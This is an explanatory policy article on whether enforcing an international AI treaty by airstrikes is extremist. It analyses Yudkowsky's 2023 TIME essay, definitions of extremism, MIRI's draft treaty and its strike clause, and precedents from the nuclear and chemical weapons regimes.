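# Is it extremist to propose enforcing an international AI treaty by military force?

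## What was proposed in 2023 and what "extremism" can mean

Under a militarily enforced AI treaty, states that agree to limit the development of artificial intelligence would also be ready to attack facilities that exceed the limit. The idea reached a mass readership in March 2023, when TIME ran an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down." Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He had warned for some twenty years about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and had come to believe it would most likely kill everyone. His essay asked governments to stop work toward ASI everywhere and to be willing to bomb data centers that continued it. Critics called this extremism, or a call for violence. Defenders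 answered that he had only stated what any enforced treaty implies.

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, wanted a six-month pause. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little, the technology site Futurism reported. AI research had taken more than sixty years to reach the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could reasonably take at least half that long. He also did not expect a second try, because if the first such system were lethal, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

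### The enforcement passage

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium, and most of the measures he listed concern hardware. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once) where developers refine the most powerful AI systems. He also wanted them to halt all large training runs, in which a developer runs data through a system and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. They would also cap compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI system, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The cap would fall over the years, since better algorithms get the same result from less compute. The core of the proposal is a compute moratorium, an agreed ban on training runs above a set amount of compute.

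He exempted no government or military. He wrote that, if he could set the rules freely, he might exempt systems trained solely on problems in biology, but he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters. He also called for immediate multinational agreements to keep the work from moving abroad, and a register of every GPU sold.

He turns to force only after this. He writes that if intelligence shows "a country outside the agreement" is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He adds that allied nuclear states should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to make large training runs less likely.

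A country "outside the agreement" is a non-party, meaning that it has not joined the treaty and so has not consented to its terms. A non-party cannot ordinarily violate a treaty, yet Yudkowsky wrote of such a country violating the moratorium. He was therefore describing something closer to an alliance issuing an ultimatum to the rest of the world than to treaty members disciplining one of their own. He later agreed on Twitter that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that declaring an intent to strike an outsider would be "extraordinary." But he thought the plan could not work without that threat, because a single large country could otherwise defeat the moratorium by staying out.

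Yudkowsky did not explain in the passage who would order a strike, how good the intelligence would have to be, what warning the target would get, or whether sanctions would come first. Others supplied those details later, most fully in a draft agreement from MIRI. The TIME essay had only a few sentences of policy and was mostly about why he expected everyone to die.

### Why the target is a data center

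Although the worry is about software, the bombs would be aimed at a building full of computers because that is where developers train the largest models. A training run is one enormous calculation divided among thousands of specialized chips. Each chip works through its share, then exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin, repeating this for weeks or months. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, so developers pack the chips close together and link them with very fast cabling, alongside the power supply and cooling they need.

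This makes the hardware the easiest part of AI development to control. Algorithms are ideas, and anyone who has a finished model can copy the file, but a large cluster is a physical object that is hard to hide from a foreign intelligence service. Its owner also has to buy the chips from somebody, which is why Yudkowsky wanted to track sales. Destroying the cluster stops any training under way there.

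A coalition that relied on airstrikes would have to attack while the cluster was under construction or training a model, before anyone had been harmed. Once training has finished, the developer can move the model elsewhere, and bombing the cluster achieves far less.

That timing makes the proposed strike preventive rather than preemptive, a distinction that matters greatly in law. A state strikes *preemptively* to forestall an enemy attack that is about to happen, and *preventively* to stop a danger that may arise later. Yudkowsky, defending the essay on Twitter, wrote of being willing to "preemptively destroy" a data center, but no attack is imminent when a cluster is only half-built, and several uncertain steps lie between it and the catastrophe he feared. He could reply that with superintelligence, states can't wait for an attack to become imminent, because by the time it is visible it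 will be too late to stop. That is an argument for striking preventively, not a reason to call the strike preemptive.

### The first objections

The press focused on the nuclear remark. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept up the research. He had actually written about accepting the risk that another country might respond to an airstrike with nuclear weapons, and he said on Twitter that he still supported the taboo against using them first. The article also misreported his proposed limit on computing power as a limit on "power draw," which means electricity use.

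Vice also raised objections that do not depend on these errors. It argued that a war would start if the United States bombed a data center in China, or China bombed one in San Antonio, and that no nuclear superpower is likely to talk another out of AI research. It also objected that nuclear weapons exist and people have seen and studied their effects, whereas the danger from AI was still a prediction in 2023. Even if all of these objections are right, the policy Vice criticized is harsher than the one in the essay.

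Futurism was friendlier, and suggested that someone who had spent his life on the subject might be worth hearing. But it described Yudkowsky as wanting to shut AI down "by any means necessary," which was the writer's phrase, not his. The phrase suggests that anyone may use any method, whereas Yudkowsky had named particular means, all of them acts of governments.

The most hostile of these early pieces was Mike Solana's *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, a column for his newsletter Pirate Wires. Solana granted that Yudkowsky had moved the debate, but complained that he had moved it "in the direction of violence." He worried that if a well-known thinker told enough people that a nearby laboratory was about to kill their children, some unstable reader might act on it. He did not suspect Yudkowsky of planning to attack engineers himself.

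In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote of "bizarre and extreme restrictions" ranging from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war. He thus counted even a ban without military enforcement as extreme. He argued that people who demand such measures rely only on the fact that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, and that they are willing to accept many deaths for the sake of precaution.

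### Three charges in one word

Solana's column makes at least three complaints. He said the belief in imminent doom belonged to "a very niche subculture of Bay Area zealots." He objected to "calls for real-world violence." He also asked whether anybody should be willing to bomb a nuclear superpower to avert a speculative apocalypse, and cautiously answered no. The word "extremist" can cover any of these complaints, and each needs its own evidence.

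Calling the proposal extremist can mean that it is a **fringe view**, which few people hold. It can also mean that the proposal is **support for unlawful violence**, meaning that it backs force without legal authority. Or it can mean that the proposal is a **severe measure**, which would do or risk very great harm regardless of how many people approve of it or who orders it.

Each of these senses appears in existing definitions. For his doctoral thesis, *The Social Construction of Extremism* (2024), J. M. Berger, a researcher who studies extremist movements, surveyed scholarly and official definitions. He found no consensus and sorted the definitions into five families. One defines extremism by distance from the beliefs of the surrounding society, which is the fringe sense. Another defines it by tactics, usually criminal violence. The sense of severity appears in ordinary dictionaries, such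 as Merriam-Webster's, which includes "advocacy of extreme measures or views." Ronald Wintrobe, one of the scholars in the survey, offered two definitions in 2002. An extremist may be someone whose position is at the edge of the political spectrum, or someone who uses methods such as bombings, whose platform may be centrist. By the first definition, a person can be an extremist without using extreme methods.

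The remaining families of definitions fit this case badly. Some governments define extremism as opposition to the state or its values, but Yudkowsky was asking states to use their power. Some psychologists define it by rigid thinking, but that is a trait of people, and people with or without it can sign the same treaty.

The fringe charge is harder to test than it sounds, although a poll could in principle settle it. Berger points out that nobody has agreed how small a minority must be before its views count as extremist, and that anyone who uses the definition can choose a convenient population. The comparison could be with American voters, AI researchers, or the world's foreign ministries. Anyone making the charge also has to say which view is supposed to be rare. People can believe that AI could kill everyone and still reject airstrikes as madness, or think that a treaty on a dangerous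 technology needs military backing without having a settled opinion about extinction. A survey about the danger of AI is therefore weak evidence of how many people support military enforcement.

Extremism can also mean support for unlawful violence. Coercion by governments acting under a law, treaty or declared policy is state enforcement, while violence by individuals or groups without legal authority is private violence. Yudkowsky defended himself with a similar distinction, between lawful force and what people ordinarily mean by "violence." This does not settle the charge, because governments can also use force illegally, and a declared policy does not make a bombing lawful. Labels from the study of terrorism also help little. Berger reserves "terrorism" for public violence by nongovernmental actors against noncombatants, so by his definition an air force could not commit it, whatever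 its target.

A policy can be severe even if it is lawful and popular, as some wars have been. Yudkowsky himself called his last resort horrible. He and his critics disagree about whether the danger is large and likely enough to justify it, and the policy's popularity and legality don't answer that question.

The American dispute over slavery, which Berger discusses at length, shows that a position can be extremist in one sense but not in another. Seventeenth-century opponents of slavery counted as extremists to those around them. An opponent who wanted to end it by legislation alone would have held a fringe view and proposed a severe measure, since it would have wiped out the basis of slaveholders' wealth, but he would have supported no unlawful violence. A slaveholder of the same period held views that were respectable among people in power. The practice he defended was legal but violent,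 and today almost everyone would call his defense of it extremist.

This quarrel made "extremist" a common English word. In an 1850 speech in favor of compromise, Senator Daniel Webster of Massachusetts complained about "the extremists of both parts of the country." He meant the abolitionists as well as the champions of slavery, and he accused both of mistaking loud and violent talk for reason. Many Americans agreed with him, but his own constituents resented the comparison. Both camps were vehement, and calling them extremist for that reason doesn't show which was right.

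### Berger's definition

Examples like these led Berger (2018) to look for a definition that does not depend on popularity. *Extremism* defines its subject as the belief that one's own group (the in-group) will always need hostile action against another group (the out-group) to survive or succeed. Members of the in-group share an identity, such as a religion, race or nation, and the out-group is whoever that identity excludes. Hostile action ranges from verbal abuse through discrimination to genocide. *Violent* extremism is the narrower case in which the in-group believes it needs violence.

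Berger holds that states can be extremist, and in The MIT Press Reader's *Anatomy of Extremism* he applied his framework to the conduct of the US immigration agency ICE in Minnesota. Official status therefore does not exempt a proposal addressed to presidents and parliaments from his definition. He also allows that violent extremists may describe their own violence as preemptive, so calling an attack preemptive does not settle whether it is extremist.

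Two conditions in Berger's definition matter here. The first is that the hostility must target a group for its identity. Berger argues that societies may regulate behavior, even when the rules conflict with a group's customs, as a minimum marriage age might. Laws written to target a group for what it is, such as the segregation laws of the American South, are extremist. The second condition is that the hostility must be unconditional. If the need for it depends on the situation and could go away, the belief falls outside the definition. Berger therefore does not consider war extremist in itself, though he does consider genocidal war extremist.

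Whether Berger's definition covers enforcement of an AI treaty depends on whether the coalition would bomb the same cluster if a different nation had built it, and whether the threat would end if the builders stopped. If a coalition enforced one limit on everybody, including its own members, and left a country alone as soon as it complied, it would be regulating conduct, however brutally. If it instead used the treaty to keep one rival people permanently without advanced computing, whatever that people did, its hostility would be tied to who they are, and the definition would begin to apply.

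In the 2023 text, Yudkowsky wanted no exceptions for anyone, told governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests," and wrote that humanity lives or dies as one, so it is unclear who the out-group would be. But he also tied survival to a readiness to use force, set no end date, and described a strike on countries outside the agreement. A critic might say that non-parties or AI developers are the out-group, but would have to show that these are identities in Berger's sense, not just names for people who are doing a certain thing and could stop. Berger accepts that questions of intent will leave gray areas.

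### The British government's definition

Governments need a definition for the more practical purpose of deciding whom to fund, meet and appear beside. The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*, published on March 14, 2024, is guidance for departments, not a criminal law, and applies to England. It replaced the wording of the 2011 Prevent Strategy and the 2015 Counter-Extremism Strategy. The 2015 text defined extremism as vocal or active opposition to "fundamental British values," which is close to the fringe sense.

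The new definition of extremism covers promoting or advancing an ideology that is "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" and has at least one of three aims: to negate or destroy the fundamental rights and freedoms of others; to undermine, overturn or replace the UK's system of parliamentary democracy and democratic rights; or to intentionally create a permissive environment in which others can do either. Officials should look first for intention. If that is unclear, they should look for a pattern of behavior, typically three or more instances within six months, though the government wants to keep this threshold flexible.

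A proposal addressed to governments does not meet the definition merely because it involves bombs. An official would have to show that the ideology behind it is based on violence, hatred or intolerance, and it would not be enough that its author accepts violence as a last resort. The official would also have to show that the ideology has one of the listed aims. The second aim, undermining democracy, is remote from a treaty that elected governments negotiate and ratify. A critic could build a case on the first, which concerns the rights of others. The government's list of extremist behaviors includes "justifying" violence toward a group to deter its members from using their legal rights, which include the right to life under the Human Rights Act, and an airstrike on a data center may kill people who work there. A defender could reply that the aim is to stop a machine from running, that the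 deaths are foreseen but are not the aim, and that the critic's reading would make almost any argument for a military operation extremist.

The UK government's guidance also protects lawful debate and campaigning, including "advocating for changes to the law by Parliament." Urging ministers to sign a treaty with military enforcement is campaigning of this kind. But the guidance also classes neo-Nazi and Islamist groups that operate lawfully as extremist because of their aims, so a lawful campaigner can still count as extremist if their ideology meets both parts of the definition.

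The third aim comes closest to Solana's fear that the essay would get somebody killed, but the government included the word "intentionally" in it. To apply it to someone who wrote a policy essay, an official would need evidence that the writer meant to encourage others to attack people's rights or the democratic system. A prediction that some reader might turn violent would not be enough.

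## How a treaty backed by force would work

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It specifies much of what Yudkowsky had left open in TIME, including who may order a strike, on what evidence, and what has to come first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call their numbers guesses, expect real negotiators to rewrite the text, and concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues published the proposal in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

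The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep registers of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Other states could join the agreement, and the council could admit some of them as members.

### What the parties would give up

The agreement sorts training runs by the compute they use. Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance notice, approved methods, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse. The parties ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, though the Technical Body may grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine. For existing models, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP of further training, because many of them are freely available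 online and nobody can take them back.

The limit of 10^24 is low. By the drafters' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation. The drafters set the limit below the level at which they expect danger because nobody can tell in advance what a new model will be able to do, and because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same computation. The head of the Technical Body could also lower the limit immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk. A training run of a size that was ordinary in 2025 could therefore expose a country to attack.

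A second set of rules covers hardware, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. The owners could keep the chips and continue running existing models, but they would have to accept continuous monitoring by inspectors, cameras and power meters, and possibly a device that lets the Executive Council switch the chips off remotely.

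The parties would also ban research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Without that ban, the limits on compute would soon have little effect. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, and one H100 chip could then do more than 16 can today.

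### From suspicion to sanctions

A case would usually begin with intelligence. Under Article X, each party uses its own satellites, intercepted signals and other remote sensing to monitor the others, and promises not to hide its activities or interfere with their monitoring. The draft encourages parties to spy on non-parties as well, but does not require it. Insiders who report a hidden cluster or a secret training run would get protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. The Technical Body passes everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, which also run their own checks.

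A party with credible information can request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Executive Council agrees, the host government has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

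Article XI adds a complaints procedure. A party that suspects a violation notifies the accused party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to clarify, half the maximum that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A dissatisfied complainant can take the matter to the Executive Council, which can demand more monitoring, order the accused state to surrender hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force. The drafters chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

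Because the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China can block an inspection of its own territory, which is a large gap in the procedure. The procedure also does not cover states that have not joined the treaty. The council may ask them for information, but they have not promised access, and they have no right to five days to explain themselves.

### Article XII, clause by clause

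Article XII classes sabotage, seizure and military action against prohibited AI development as "Protective Actions." It opens by claiming self-defense, though international law might not accept that claim. The drafters reason that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every party, and that Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognizes a right of self-defense. They add that the danger would be so large and arrive so fast that defense may require "pre-emptive" action. Like Yudkowsky, they use that word for strikes that are mostly preventive.

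The second clause lets a party act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working toward superintelligence, or imminently intends to, in breach of the rules on training, chips, chip factories, monitoring or research. The clause does not define credible evidence or name anyone who must confirm it beforehand, so the attacking government decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough. It also does not need to show that the target wants superintelligence, because under Article II anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build it. That would include a government that trained a very large translation system without permission.

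Article XII gives the power to act to "a State Party," so a single state can act without a recommendation from the Executive Council or authorization from the Security Council. No party has to use force, but Article I obliges each of them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in non-party states.

Oddly, the agreement requires the consent of both the United States and China for an inspection but lets a state launch an airstrike on its own. If China vetoed an inspection of a Chinese site, the United States could still attack that site under the agreement, provided that it had credible evidence and judged the attack necessary and proportionate.

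The drafters write that Protective Actions should be a last resort, after measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. This order applies only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations," and the drafters do not specify how many of these measures a government must try, or for how long. MIRI's later *Summary* of the agreement describes the rule more strictly, as a duty to refrain from force except in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives, though Article XII itself contains no equivalent of "exhausting."

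The permitted means include cyber operations, seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware and the facilities that directly support it. The list is open-ended because it begins with "such as." Attackers must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements," which leaves commanders considerable discretion.

The limits on aims are firmer. A party may act only to stop the development or deployment of superintelligence. It may not use the action to change a regime, take resources, pursue wider military goals, or annex or permanently occupy land. It must also publish a statement of the action's purpose, the activities and assets it targets, and the conditions under which it will stop. That statement may come when the action starts or "as soon as security permits," so the target isn't guaranteed a warning.

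A Protective Action ends when the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has stopped, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed. The builders can therefore end the hostility by stopping the work, which makes it conditional in the sense that matters to Berger's definition of extremism.

The parties also make an unusual promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation, an act of aggression or a justification for using force themselves, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. Taken literally, this means that if the United States bombed a Chinese data center in accordance with Article XII, China would already have promised not to retaliate. But the promise depends on the attacked country accepting that the attack met the conditions, which its government would have strong reasons to deny.

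The Executive Council reviews each action afterward. If it finds that the attacker acted unnecessarily, disproportionately or against the wrong target, it can apply the penalties in Article XI, including sanctions. Such a finding, too, requires consensus, so each of the two leading powers can block one against itself. The draft provides no compensation for a country bombed by mistake.

### Four years or 28 hours

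The exception for time-sensitive situations matters more than its few words suggest, as a calculation shows. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second when it works with numbers stored in 16 bits. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach half that speed. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second.

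At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about four years. Clusters of this size are left unmonitored because their owners would need that long to break the limit. A cluster of 20,000 H100s is 1,250 times as fast and finishes the same run in about 28 hours.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the 16 chips would need two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. With 8-bit numbers, the large cluster would need only 14 hours. Both versions probably underestimate the large cluster's time, since big clusters usually lose more time to communication than small ones.

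The drafters also estimated how hard it would be to find clusters of various sizes. Next to the training times, at 16-bit precision and half speed, their estimates look like this:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | Likely a challenge |
| 100 | about 8 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | about 23 days | Unclear |
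| 10,000 | about 56 hours | Likely fairly easy |
| 100,000 | under 6 hours | Easy |

The clusters that are easiest for a foreign government to find also leave it the least time to respond. A state with 20,000 chips could finish a prohibited training run almost four days before the five-day deadline for answering a complaint. In those five days, it could do more than four times the permitted amount of training. About 4,700 chips would be enough to finish one prohibited run in that time. Inspections would be little better at stopping a run, because a host that delayed access until the deadline could by then have completed six-sevenths of a 28-hour run.

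Sanctions cannot work in 28 hours, and the Security Council is unlikely to decide anything in that time. If the time to respond is counted from the start of training, the exception for time-sensitive violations would cover nearly every violation by a well-equipped state, and force would be the only serious measure used.

But the other states can respond before the cluster is finished, because assembling 20,000 chips takes time and Article V makes an undeclared cluster a violation while it is still under construction. They might have months for diplomacy and sanctions, provided that they notice the construction. They would also face greater uncertainty, since they would be threatening to attack an unfinished building whose future use they could only infer.

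A training run of 10^24 FLOP is also unlikely to end the world. The limit includes a safety margin, and if danger began at a hundred times that amount, 20,000 chips would need almost four months to reach it. A cautious government could treat a run just over the limit as a reason to send inspectors. But it would have to guess where the danger begins, and the drafters set the limit low because they think nobody can know that.

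The hardest case is a state that already has a large declared cluster and expels the inspectors. It would not need months to build one, so other states would have only hours to respond. A remote switch could shut the cluster down without bombing it, if the switch worked and the owner had not disabled it. The drafters recognize the general problem of a short *breakout time*, the time between a state's decision to build superintelligence and its success. Decommissioning the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more. The drafters decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that monitoring and a visible readiness to enforce the rules will be enough.

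### Outsiders and states that leave

Article XII applies to non-parties on the same terms as to parties. Its wording repeats the oddity in the TIME essay, since it refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" articles they never accepted. An outsider is worse off than a member because it cannot buy AI chips from the coalition without special permission and has no complaint procedure, yet it can still be the target of a strike. The coalition also has less protection when it attacks a non-party, because the pledge not to retaliate does not bind that country or any of its allies outside the agreement.

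A state cannot regain the freedom to develop dangerous AI by leaving the treaty. Article XV lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a condition familiar from arms control treaties. The party must give twelve months' notice and spend that year making itself unable to build dangerous AI, by handing over or permanently disabling its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence shows that it is working toward superintelligence.

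The drafters acknowledge that these exit conditions go further than any they could readily find in past treaties. They wanted to stop a state from building up chips and factories as a member and then leaving with them. They also mention stronger measures that they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. As drafted, Article XV works only if the departing state cooperates. A government that leaves to build superintelligence has no reason to surrender its chips first, and if it refuses, the remaining parties have only Article XII to rely on.

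### Two earlier versions and a treaty without strikes

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, did not concentrate power in Washington and Beijing. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The draft provides for a fifteen-member Executive Council, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states from different regions. Most decisions, including approval of a challenge inspection, need only a majority, and nobody has a veto.

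Article XII is nearly identical in the two versions, and both let a single party attack. The rules for what happens before and after an attack differ. Under the earlier version, a majority could send inspectors into the United States or China over that country's objection, and could condemn an attack by either one. The council would also have to report on each attack to a conference of all parties, and any party could block an amendment. Under the November version, the Executive Council can amend the whole agreement by itself, so at the outset two governments can rewrite the rules for everyone.

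Scher and colleagues argue that the newer arrangement reflects where power lies, since no AI agreement is viable without both countries, and that a small council can respond faster. The arrangement makes it easier to imagine the two governments signing, but it also weakens the safeguards against the states with the most chips and the strongest air forces. Those states are the most likely to violate the agreement on a large scale and to enforce it by bombing.

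In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented a still earlier treaty text with sixteen articles and a limit of eight H100s. Its enforcement measures ranged from extra inspections to sanctions and, as a last resort, the destruction of AI infrastructure. He expected many people to find his proposals "very crazy," but said governments had done similar things to stop other dangerous technologies.

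A treaty can cap compute without containing a strike clause. Miotti (2023) drafted such a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while at the AI company Conjecture. The draft sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP and starts regulation at 10^21. The parties agree to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, and negotiate the creation of an agency to verify compliance. They also prepare emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run or cutting off access to a model. They settle disputes about the treaty by negotiation or other peaceful means. A party can leave after six months' notice without giving up its hardware.

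Miotti's text does not authorize one state to attack another, or address what to do about a state that never joins. This complicates the defense that Yudkowsky merely described what any enforced treaty implies. States can write an AI treaty that leaves force to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members holds a veto. A defender can answer that such a treaty would fail against a determined state, and that governments would then have to decide whether to use force without any agreed rules. That answer supports the need for force, but a defender who gives it also concedes that treaty drafters can choose whether to include the strike clause.

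### Why the drafters put force in writing

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left the threat unstated, as similar agreements often do. They chose to state it because deterrence is central to their plan and works better when everyone knows the consequences. Warnings about extinction will not move a government that believes superintelligence will make it rich and safe, but that government may still give up the work if it expects to lose its AI chips before finishing.

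Their other reason for mentioning force openly is that the treaty can then limit its use by forbidding annexation, requiring a public explanation and providing for review. An unspoken threat comes with no such conditions. MIRI's *Summary* goes further and presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict. On this view, states that grasp the danger of superintelligence may attack anyone who tries to build it, whether or not a treaty exists. Inspections, a complaint procedure and an orderly withdrawal process give them alternatives to try first.

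How convincing this is depends on what governments would do without Article XII. If they would bomb rogue data centers anyway, the article limits attacks that would otherwise be unrestricted. If they would hesitate, it makes bombing easier, because it gives them a justification in advance and other parties promise not to punish the attacker. The drafters expect that leaders who understand the threat will be willing to use limited force. The United States and China would presumably have reached that view before signing. But every party would have the power to strike, including any that joined for access to chips and had an old quarrel with a neighbor. The safeguards against such a party are the ban on pretexts and the council's review, which both take effect only after it has decided to attack.

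### Whether a coalition is enough

The drafters agree with their critics that a partial halt is dangerous, because the most careful developers would lose their lead to the least careful ones. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries did not, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

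In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI's governance team argued that a coalition can succeed even if some countries don't join, because it would control the supply of AI chips. NVIDIA designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits, and three firms dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. A country outside the coalition would find it extremely hard to replace all of these suppliers at once, and the chips it already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

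Much of the remaining enforcement would rely on incentives. States that join would get supervised computing power, technical help and cost-sharing for monitoring. States that stay out would face bans on their exports of AI services, and broader trade restrictions if they persist. Parties would also forbid their own citizens to assist banned research abroad, and MIRI wants researchers who move to a non-party to know that they still risk arrest. If these measures fail, parties would use force in steps, moving from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

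MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) also compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance of the kind that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat, and it points out the shortcomings of the usual comparison with nonproliferation treaties. The alliance comparison fits Article XII well, under which the parties reserve the right to act against anyone, including states that never agreed to the rules.

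The case for a coalition is strongest when the country outside it has few chips and cannot make them. It is much weaker when that country already has many, so MIRI considers it vital that all countries with many chips join. China's membership matters both because it has large stocks of chips and because it is trying to build every stage of the supply chain itself. Countries outside the coalition could also keep improving their algorithms until small clusters were enough to develop dangerous AI, although MIRI thinks this would take a state with little compute many years.

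Scher acknowledged that he did not know how to verify some parts of the agreement. Inspectors might miss small data centers, and he called the ban on research one of the plan's big question marks. Both problems grow with delay, as chips spread and governments that expect an agreement have time to hide some. He also assumed that humans would still be doing most AI research when the agreement took effect. If AI systems took over that work, inspectors would have to find out what people were using finished models for, which is much harder than keeping track of a few thousand scientists.

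## What existing arms-control regimes do about violators and outsiders

When critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, he answered that every law and treaty is ultimately backed by force. He wrote on Twitter that anyone who wants an international treaty to work may have to accept sanctions that starve families, or a war. Some of his defenders said he was only asking governments to treat advanced AI as they already treat nuclear and biological weapons.

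The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons are a partial precedent for enforcing an AI treaty by force. Under both, a serious violation can go to the United Nations Security Council, which can authorize military force. But neither treaty gives its members a right to attack a violator on their own.

### How a nuclear violation reaches the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes five of its members as nuclear powers and forbids the rest to acquire nuclear weapons. The rest must also accept *safeguards*, a system of inspections and nuclear material records run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

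Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach "forthwith" and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership by a two-thirds vote.

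The agency has no harsher penalties of its own. The penalties it has would hurt a country that depends on it for fuel or equipment, but a country with its own uranium and engineers would lose little.

In *IAEA safeguards* (2022), John Carlson of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation explains that the standard safeguards agreement lets the IAEA's Board of Governors act when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The agreement also covers material diverted to "purposes unknown," because its negotiators thought inspectors were unlikely to catch a state with a finished weapon. Carlson argues that the Board still needs enough evidence to conclude that a diversion to weapons is more likely than not, and that it must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

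MIRI's draft addresses the same difficulty with its presumption about unauthorized training. But its Article XII lets the attacking government judge the evidence, whereas under nuclear safeguards a board of 35 countries judges it, and the board's finding leads only to a report.

The MIRI draft also differs from the nuclear regime in where it puts the veto, allowing one on inspections but not on airstrikes. In the nuclear regime, the IAEA Board decides whether a state has breached its safeguards agreement by a simple majority of those voting, and no country has a veto. Any decision to use force would be made in the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has one. It is therefore fairly easy to declare a state in breach and hard to get permission to bomb it.

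By 2022, after half a century of safeguards, the IAEA had reported only six countries for non-compliance: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011).

### The chemical weapons route

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans the possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. It has its own inspectorate, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and an Executive Council that handles day-to-day compliance. If the council asks a member to correct a problem and the member misses the deadline, the full conference of members can suspend that member's rights under the convention.

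For more serious cases, Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the conference "recommend collective measures to States Parties in conformity with international law." Ralf Trapp, who advised negotiators of the convention and later worked at the OPCW for thirteen years, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that such measures do not involve the use of force, which remains the prerogative of the Security Council. In cases of "particular gravity," the conference must bring the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

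*Article XI Dispute Resolution*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the complaint procedure in MIRI's draft treaty borrows from three articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including Article XII. MIRI's own Article XII goes further than anything in the convention by permitting strikes.

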